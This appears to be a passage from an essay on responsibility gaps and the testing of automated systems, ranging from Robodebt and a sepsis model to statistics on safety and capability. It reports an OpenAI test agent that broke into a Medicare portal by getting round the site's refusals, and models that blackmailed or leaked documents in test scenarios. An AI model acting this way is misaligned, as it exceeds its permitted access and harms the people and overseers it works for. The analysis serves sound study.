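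3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a given case.
4. Society can't do without such machines.
5. So there will be harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias thinks that a learning machine breaks the usual way of dividing blame between a product's user and its maker. With a candle, there is a shared understanding of how to use it, which serves as a kind of manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is therefore to blame, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. In another example, a robot dog discovers that it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child.

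Neither machine can do much. The claim about prediction depends on learning in use, which a very simple device can do. Capability matters to the claim that society can't do without these machines, since Matthias thinks simpler programs could not handle jobs such as traffic control or medical diagnosis. He also says that conventional software leaves no responsibility gap, because its programmer wrote every line and can "rightly be held responsible for any misbehaviour". On his account, the small lender's points rule leaves no gap.

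Matthias's argument is weakest on how much a person has to foresee to be responsible. He rejects the reply that the maker of the lifts knows how often they perform badly, because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. But people often blame each other on statistical grounds. A company that knowingly sells brakes that fail once in a thousand journeys can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which car would crash. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. That leaves cases in which the risk was reasonable and the buyers knew about it, and these look a lot like ordinary accidents. In his own example of such an accident, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, and society bears the cost because nobody is to blame.

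Still, even a very weak machine can leave a real gap in responsibility. Suppose that an adaptive industrial controller of the 1970s, which could only adjust a process, had scalded a worker the first time it began to oscillate. The engineers had tested it by the standards of the time and could not have foreseen the failure, so nobody would have met the conditions for blame. This supports the weak claim, but only narrowly, because once engineers understood the fault, the next injury would have been somebody's negligence.

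### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hits its intended target and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow's argument against using such weapons has these steps.

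1. War can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong people, or if it makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because his orders no longer determine what it does.
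4. The weapon is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine that can't suffer can't be punished.
5. So it is unethical to use the weapon.

The requirement that somebody answer for deaths in war doesn't depend on what machines can do, but the claims about programmers and officers apply only to a machine that acts on its own aims and revises them as it learns. Sparrow doesn't think the missiles of 2007 raised a new problem, because an officer who fires one accepts the risk that it will land in the wrong place, just as he would with long-range artillery. The claim about punishment holds only while the machine falls short of being a person. The gap in responsibility therefore arises only with machines that are capable enough to make choices but not capable enough to answer for them. Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who can decide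 whom to shoot but are too young to be responsible for it.

Sparrow holds a threshold view of responsibility for weapons, and his threshold is much higher than the level of Matthias's lift. Matthias thinks that unpredictable behaviour is enough to leave nobody responsible, but Sparrow says that the officer would still be responsible if the weapon were only unpredictable, as with artillery.

Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects armies to drop this requirement as combat gets too fast for people, and he doubts that approval means much when a pilot depends on software to mark each aircraft on his screen as friend or foe. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system, such as this pilot, to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect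 the passengers. The operator can take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude stalled the plane. Much of the blame fell on them. The clerk who confirms four hundred loan refusals in a morning is in a similar position, though her system is only a points rule. In these cases somebody answers for the harm, but it is the wrong person, or at least not the only person who should.

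### Four barriers in ordinary software

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, was already worried in 1996 that conventional computer programs were eroding accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, return to her four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

The barrier she called "many hands" arises when so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say whose fault a harm was. Another arises when developers talk about bugs as if nobody could have prevented them. People may also blame the computer, as the lender's call centre does when it tells an applicant that the system declined her. And companies can own software and profit from it while refusing liability for what it does, usually in the licence terms.

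One of the best-known examples is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some fatal. The Ethics Unwrapped teaching case on the Therac-25 applies all of Nissenbaum's barriers to it. The machine's software was not intelligent and did not learn.

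Unlike the gaps that Matthias and Sparrow describe, Nissenbaum's barriers leave people who are responsible, but hide them or let them avoid the consequences. Learning systems make the problem of many hands worse. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) lists the parties who may have contributed to such a system, including people who collected the data, people who labelled it, and developers of the tools used in training. The number of contributors depends more on how companies build modern systems than on how well the systems perform, so a bad model can have as long a supply chain as a good one.

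### Robodebt

An Australian welfare scheme shows how long such barriers can last, even when the software does only simple arithmetic. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the income that people had declared while on benefits with the annual income that their employers had reported to the tax office. Staff used to investigate differences themselves, for example by contacting employers. Under the new scheme, which the public came to call Robodebt, the department wrote to people whose figures differed and asked them to explain, often about earnings from years before. If they didn't reply or no longer had their payslips, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

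Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so this gave the right answer only for someone with steady earnings. For example, an invented claimant had no work for the first half of the year and claimed Newstart, the main unemployment payment at the time. She found a job in January, stopped claiming, and earned $1,600 a fortnight until June. Under the 2016–17 income test, a single person could earn $104 a fortnight without losing any benefit. The benefit then fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between $104 and $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

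| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in 13 fortnights on benefit | $0 each | $800 each |
| Income in 13 fortnights in work | $1,600 each | $800 each |
| Income for the year | $20,800 | $20,800 |
| Benefit overpaid each fortnight | $0 | $402.60 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,233.80 |

The overpayment of $402.60 is half of $150 plus 60% of $546. This woman declared everything correctly and owes nothing, yet she gets a bill for more than $5,000 and has to prove it wrong to clear the debt. Early in the scheme, the department could also add a 10% recovery fee.

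According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. It had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people. It agreed to repay the money and added A$112 million in compensation in a settlement that the court approved in 2021. In 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

In 2021, the judge who approved the settlement thought the evidence pointed to an enormous blunder more than to officials who knew they were breaking the law. A Royal Commission, an inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, then went through the documents and reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts based on averaging would not comply with the law. A briefing to the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, said the plan would need new legislation,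 but the proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said it would not. The commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask what had changed, a finding he rejects. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, knew the proposal was misleading and kept quiet.

The department received more warnings later. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor stopped using averaging. In 2018 a law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice, which officials never had finalised. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019.

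Several people had the knowledge and control that blame requires, so Robodebt was not a responsibility gap in the strict sense, but investigators took years to show this. The distinction made little difference to a claimant in 2017. Her letter came from a computer system, the call centre could not explain the debt, and she could not reach the people who had seen the legal advice. Individual penalties came late and were light. In 2024 the public service's watchdog found that twelve current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had already left. An audit reported in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* found that the agency, since renamed Services Australia, had still not fully carried out the commission's recommendations on data matching.

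### A bereavement fare

The same question can be easy to settle, as a dispute over a chatbot shows. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the reduction after travel. When he applied, Air Canada refused.

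In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had given him inaccurate information. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had failed in its duty to take reasonable care that the website was accurate.

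The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot worked, because Moffatt had a screenshot, had dealt with only one company, and could show exactly what he had lost. None of this depended on how capable the chatbot was, so the decision would presumably have been the same if a much better language model had given him the wrong advice. The case is a good argument against the idea that automated decisions inherently leave nobody responsible. Robodebt's victims also had a single organisation to complain to, but they had no copy of the legal advice about the scheme.

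### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, a far more capable system did something its makers had not asked it to do. OpenAI was internally testing an AI agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which ran Robodebt under an earlier name, also runs this site.

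The agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the site's public interface without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the site had refused some of the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around the refusals. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

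Responsibility for the delay in reporting the break-in is easier to assign than responsibility for the break-in itself. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company told the government only on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and that its response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. People at OpenAI knew what had happened and could have told the government sooner, so they met the usual conditions for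 blame regardless of how capable the agent was.

It is harder to say who answers for the break-in. Nobody told the agent to break in, and OpenAI says that its models "took actions we did not intend". The company did choose to give an agent with reduced safeguards access to live websites, and to ask it questions whose answers might not be public. Those choices make a decent case for negligence. But no document like the legal advice on Robodebt has emerged to show that someone at OpenAI expected a break-in. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, so that could have been a warning only for later tests.

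ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that Marles said in September the incident raised questions about whether somebody had broken the law. By November it seemed that nobody had. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent got in without breaking any current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. The federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, which is a weak basis for concluding that there wasn't one. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations of its review but not the findings.

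There is a plausible legal reason, however. Australia's basic federal offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. A human researcher who got round the site's refusals might well have committed it. On the facts known so far, no OpenAI employee had that intention or knowledge, and the agent can't be guilty of anything. This is close to Sparrow's middle band, since the machine was capable enough to choose a means nobody had given it but couldn't answer for the choice. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, which will be too late to cover what happened in June 2026.

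### Whether there are any gaps to fill

Several philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is overblown. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding people responsible can mean asking them to explain themselves, judging what an action shows about their character, or penalizing them. If one of these doesn't fit a case involving a machine, another usually will. Peter Königs (2022) asks those who believe in such gaps to say exactly when one occurs and why it would be so bad. We already live with accidents that are nobody's fault, and if autonomous systems caused less harm overall than people do, a few more blameless accidents might be acceptable.

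The law gives the sceptics a good deal of support. As Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain, a victim can sue for negligence, but in some cases she doesn't have to prove that anyone behaved badly. Under strict liability, somebody who uses a dangerous thing for her own purposes pays if that danger causes harm. Under product liability, a producer pays for harm caused by a defect, regardless of fault. An expert group set up by the European Commission concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems don't need legal personality, because the harm they do can and should be attributed to existing people and organisations.

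In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough rank could also volunteer to accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Sparrow's objection that it would be unfair to punish an officer for something he couldn't control is much weaker if the officer was free to decline the job and knew what he was accepting. A bank could do the same by naming a director who answers for every refusal.

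These replies show that a society can usually decide who will answer for a machine, even when nobody deserves blame in the ordinary sense. Assigning responsibility this way works less well when the victim wants more than money. Compensation for Robodebt came out of public funds, so taxpayers bore the cost of what officials did, and the payments alone did not show claimants who had ignored the legal advice. To establish liability, a victim may also have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her loss, which can be very hard if nobody can understand how the system works. None of these practices can start until somebody notices the harm.

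Most of the trouble in these cases came from people who disclaimed responsibility, kept quiet, or passed a problem on, which would have been just as easy with a much weaker or stronger machine. Harm does become harder to foresee as a system becomes more capable. The lender's rule can only accept or refuse, so the lender's directors can think about both outcomes before they adopt it. An agent that can write code and search the internet has far more ways to finish a task, including some its owner has never considered, so the excuse that nobody could have known is more believable. Each incident that a company discloses makes that excuse less believable, but a capable agent can also fail in a new way the next time, whereas the industrial controller kept repeating the same fault.

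Capable systems can also help establish what happened. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of past agent runs, and says it now spends more than US$500,000 a day having its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. The lender's rule leaves no comparable record. But such records belong to the company that might be to blame, and in the Medicare case it took 83 days for the Australian government to hear what was in them.

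## Systems put to work before they are shown to work

A bank can give a refused borrower a clear reason and a named person to complain to, and still be using a rule that cannot predict who will repay. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that deployed AI systems often do not work. They call the belief that these systems do work the functionality assumption, and argue that even critics of AI tend to hold it. Research on fairness, for example, often looks for a balance between fairness and accuracy, which makes little sense if the system was never accurate.

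To show how systems fail, they started with a database of more than 800 incidents that journalists helped compile. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a product described as AI or data-driven did harm because the technology failed, and sorted the causes into four classes.

| Class of failure | What it covers | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data cannot reveal what the system is meant to predict | Researchers at Harrisburg University claimed in 2020 to predict criminality from people's faces |
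| Engineering failures | Poor design, careless construction or missing safety features | Idaho set limits on care for disabled people using a formula built on badly flawed records |
| Failures after deployment | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks or uses nobody planned for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | False or misleading claims about what a product can do | Amazon promoted face-matching software to police at a setting that wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots |

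Idaho's formula was simple, but it had all three problems that can follow from delegating a decision. When people's allowances suddenly dropped, the state told the American Civil Liberties Union that the method was a trade secret. A court later forced the state to disclose it, revealing that the developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and nonsensical data. The officials who heard appeals said that questioning the result was beyond their authority and expertise.

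The 283 cases can't show how often AI systems fail, because a database of controversies leaves out systems that work without incident. They are better evidence of how systems fail, and many of these kinds of failure don't require sophisticated technology.

A system that doesn't work is a safety problem when people rely on it. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that its owner could silence with a wave of the hand, after the company found in testing that other movements might switch it off by accident. The alarm could then fail to wake a family that was relying on it. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged about 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. Because the state acted on these accusations, one of the people flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. The state took two years to clear him.

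Raji and colleagues also call the fear of losing control of a very intelligent machine "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can work too well. This argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal did not work as its makers intended, but it was capable enough to get round the site's refusals.

### A warning system for sepsis

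Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and hospitals save more patients if they treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about it. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula that gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time outside researchers tested it thoroughly.

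*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The researchers measured the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The researchers found 0.63, while Epic's documents put the figure between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare.

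Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Most of the patients whose sepsis it detected received antibiotics in time anyway, and only 183 did not.

Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a small sample does not explain the gap between the claim and the result. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient fell ill. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it may have scored well partly by identifying patients whom doctors already suspected of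 having an infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Staff at these hospitals still decided on treatment, because they could ignore the model's alerts. But when the model misses a case, staff have no alert to review, and the patient depends on somebody noticing the illness without the model's help.

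Epic's second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old version at all four. However, when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many more cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

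Epic had tested the new version at three sites, but this was the first large outside test across several health systems, and it appeared more than three years after the release. Although the new version was clearly better, hundreds of hospitals had adopted it in much the same way as the old one.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a benefits office tests a system on *n* claims and finds no wrongful denials. If the true rate of wrongful denials is *p* and the claims are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that the office can't reject is therefore the solution of

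(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the system decides 300 claims without a wrongful denial, the office can be 95% confident that it wrongly denies fewer than about 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the office needs about 30,000 claims without a wrongful denial. If a caseworker takes half an hour to check each one, that is 15,000 hours, or more than eight years' work for one person.

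The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate of wrongful denials were 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of processing 30,000 claims without one. If the office found one wrongful denial, it would need about 47,000 claims in total, with no further wrongful denials, to support the same conclusion.

Exposing a bad system takes far less work. If a system wrongly denied one claim in five, a sample of 14 claims would contain at least one mistake 95% of the time. Robodebt's averaging gave wrong results for people with uneven earnings, who are common among benefit claimants, so checking a few dozen files against payslips would probably have revealed the problem.

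Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driverless system, in simulation and on a test track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a crash within about 1,000 miles.

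### Proving that a car is safe

It is hard to show that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver, because people drive so many miles for each death. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

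| What the test must show | Failure-free sample needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 wrongful denial in 100 | 300 claims |
| Fewer than 1 wrongful denial in 10,000 | 30,000 claims |
| Fewer than 77 road injuries per 100 million miles, the 2013 rate | 3.9 million miles |
| Fewer than 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, the 2013 rate | 275 million miles |

The same car must drive about 70 times as many miles to support the conclusion about deaths as the one about injuries, because injuries are about 70 times as common. The formula doesn't include capability. A better system is more likely to pass, but a ten-line rule and a large neural network both need 30,000 clean claims to support the same conclusion about wrongful denials.

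An engineer can learn what a simple lending rule does by reading it instead of sampling its decisions, but reading it won't show whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid their loans. To find out, the lender needs as much evidence as it would for a neural network.

Waymo's driverless taxis have the best public record. The newest peer-reviewed study of them, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), comes from the company and covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbags or suspected serious injuries than human drivers in the same places. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. In insurance data covering 25.3 million miles, the cars also had 92% fewer injury claims than the average driver, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous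 Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even minor knocks that a human driver would not, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo's cars had driven very few miles, they had 3% more crashes than human drivers.

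That study provides good evidence about ordinary crashes but very little about deaths. None of its crashes was fatal, but human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes for every 50 million miles, so they would also have covered that distance without a fatal crash about a third of the time.

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, just under the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. By its count, its cars were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. The result is impressive, but the count combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't establish that the miles were free of deaths, as the calculation requires. Waymo also changed its software and service areas over those miles.

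### When the assumptions fail

The formula works only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the test conditions resemble those of actual use. Software trials are often not independent, because software makes the same mistake in every similar case. If 29,000 of the benefits office's 30,000 test claims come from people with steady jobs, only 1,000 come from everyone else. If the test finds no wrongful denials in that smaller group, the office can conclude only that the group's rate is below 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the limit for all 30,000 claims.

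An update breaks the second assumption. Unless the office has good reason to think the new version behaves like the old one, it must start counting again. If the supplier updates its model every month, the office would need 30,000 new claims each time. The system and its surroundings can also change at once. CBT News reports that Waymo is moving into new cities despite a series of recalls and federal scrutiny of particular incidents. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not yet operated, or to other companies.

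Giving a system a wider range of tasks creates a similar problem, because each kind of task needs its own evidence. An agent that handles 50 kinds of request would need 1.5 million clean cases to meet the 1-in-10,000 standard on all of them. Success at one kind of task may be weak evidence of success at another. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that models could handle tasks 40 to 100 times longer in software and mathematics than in work that required them to look at a computer screen. Companies tend to give more capable systems a wider range of work, so capability indirectly increases the amount of testing needed, even though it does not appear in the formula.

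### Running out of hard tasks

Testers also run short of tasks that are hard enough for the most capable systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated tracker, still warned in August 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

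METR's estimates are uncertain because its set has only about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. If an agent succeeds at nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show where the curve should fall. In March 2026, METR wrote that the choice of tasks alone often made its estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting the curve in another reasonable way could also lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

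Harder tests take a lot of expert time to make. If METR added a hundred 40-hour tasks, experts would need 4,000 hours to complete each one once. Even then, a 50% success rate would be far too low for most unsupervised work, and average success is a poor guide to rare failures. Showing that an agent fails at fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks of 16 hours each would take 30,000 such tasks, or 480,000 hours of work if a person had to do each one first. Some capable models can also detect that they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

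Anyone with the records could have tested the lender's points rule or Epic's first model in a few months, but adequate tests don't yet exist for the longest tasks that new agents attempt. The difficulty of verification therefore varies with capability, contrary to the strong claim. It also depends on what the owner delegates. A shop that uses a very capable agent only to decide small refunds can test it on refunds, without knowing how it would perform on a month-long software project. The shop does need to be sure that the agent can't do anything else.

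### Testing in use

Given these numbers, one could object that verification before use is impossible. Nobody can drive 275 million miles before putting a car on the road, so requiring that much proof in advance amounts to a ban. On this view, the only real test is to use the system under supervision.

Some evidence can come only from use. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, describe crash data from the company's service as part of how it determines safety. But earlier tests can still rule out a bad system. Tests on a track were enough to show that Autoware.Universe was not ready for public roads, and one hospital system's records were enough to show that Epic's first model performed poorly.

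A company can combine the two kinds of evidence through staged deployment, giving a system more autonomy and authority as results come in. The benefits office could first run its system silently on 3,000 claims that caseworkers are deciding. If the system makes no wrongful denials, its true rate of wrongful denials is probably below 1 in 1,000. The office could then let it decide 5,000 claims alone, expecting no more than about five wrongful denials, and keep enough staff to find and correct them. Waymo also expanded gradually. It drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, and it started with similarly low mileage in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

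The early stages of deployment expose people to risks they may not have agreed to. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian even though a driver was in the car to supervise it. Investigators criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to monitor its drivers. A good record under supervision can also be misleading, because it reflects the performance of both the system and its supervisor, and the company usually plans to remove the supervisor.

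Silent testing isn't always possible either. In the 2026 sepsis study, Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model without showing anyone the alerts, but the hospitals depended on those alerts to care for patients. This made the results harder to interpret, because an alert might prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and the researchers used those same orders to decide who had an infection. An alert could therefore increase the chance that it was counted as correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

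Outsiders can check a staged deployment only if the company publishes enough data. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because its competitors released little or no mileage data and no national rule required them to. The researchers had to reduce 1,692 overlapping reports to 977 separate incidents before reading them, and say this method can't keep up as the fleets grow.

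Introducing a system in stages works best when early failures are small and somebody can correct them. If a benefits office underpays a claimant, it can pay her what it owes and apologise. The missile defence system planned under the Strategic Defense Initiative had no small first stage, because only a real missile attack could have tested it under the conditions of use.

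## What measurements across weak and strong models show

If the strong claim were true, weak and strong systems would do about equally well on safety tests. Researchers have run such tests on dozens of language models, from very small ones to some of the best commercial ones. The tests measure how often a model does something harmful and how consistently it performs. None measures responsibility gaps, so the results could refute the strong claim but not fully confirm it.

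### Two rankings of the same models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a general method for comparing safety with capability. The models they tested are long out of date, but the method is still useful. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the tests so that each had the same average and spread. They used the first principal component as each model's capability score. This is the weighted total of the twelve scores that varies most from model to model. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, so this one number captured about 71% of the variation in all the scores. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger models, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

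They then ranked the models by capability and by safety, and calculated how far the two rankings agreed. This rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. If *n* is the number of models and *d* is the gap between a model's two ranks, then, as long as no models tie, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

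Suppose four models rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th on capability, and 2nd, 1st, 4th and 3rd on safety. Each model's two ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. Ren and colleagues arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer, so a positive correlation means that stronger models tended to be safer, and a negative one means that they tended to be less safe.

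| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
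| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −0.67 |

If the strong claim were right, every number in the last column would be close to zero. Ren and colleagues were concerned about a different problem, which they call safetywashing. When a test follows capability as closely as ETHICS does, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety. A model can also get better at recognising wrong actions without getting better at avoiding them. Ren and colleagues noted, with some caution, that the high correlations in ethics came from a test of what models know, and the negative ones from tests of what models tend to do.

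Most of those tests only asked models for text. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited tests of agents, using models from 2024 and 2025 and a capability score based on two exams of factual and scientific knowledge. They also gave the models 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail somebody or leak documents. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Safety scores, where higher again means safer, had a correlation of about −0.45 with capability across 21 models, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse.

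This apparent evidence that capability makes models more dangerous weakened as the sample grew, with a correlation of only −0.16 across 40 models. The 95% interval for the change, −0.25 to +0.78, includes zero, so it is unclear whether the relationship really became weaker or the smaller sample happened to exaggerate it. Among models from the same developer, the correlations averaged −0.14. On a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, the average correlation within developers was +0.26.

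Wang and colleagues also show how misleading a small sample can be. Early on, with seven models, they found a strong trade-off between two safety tests (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

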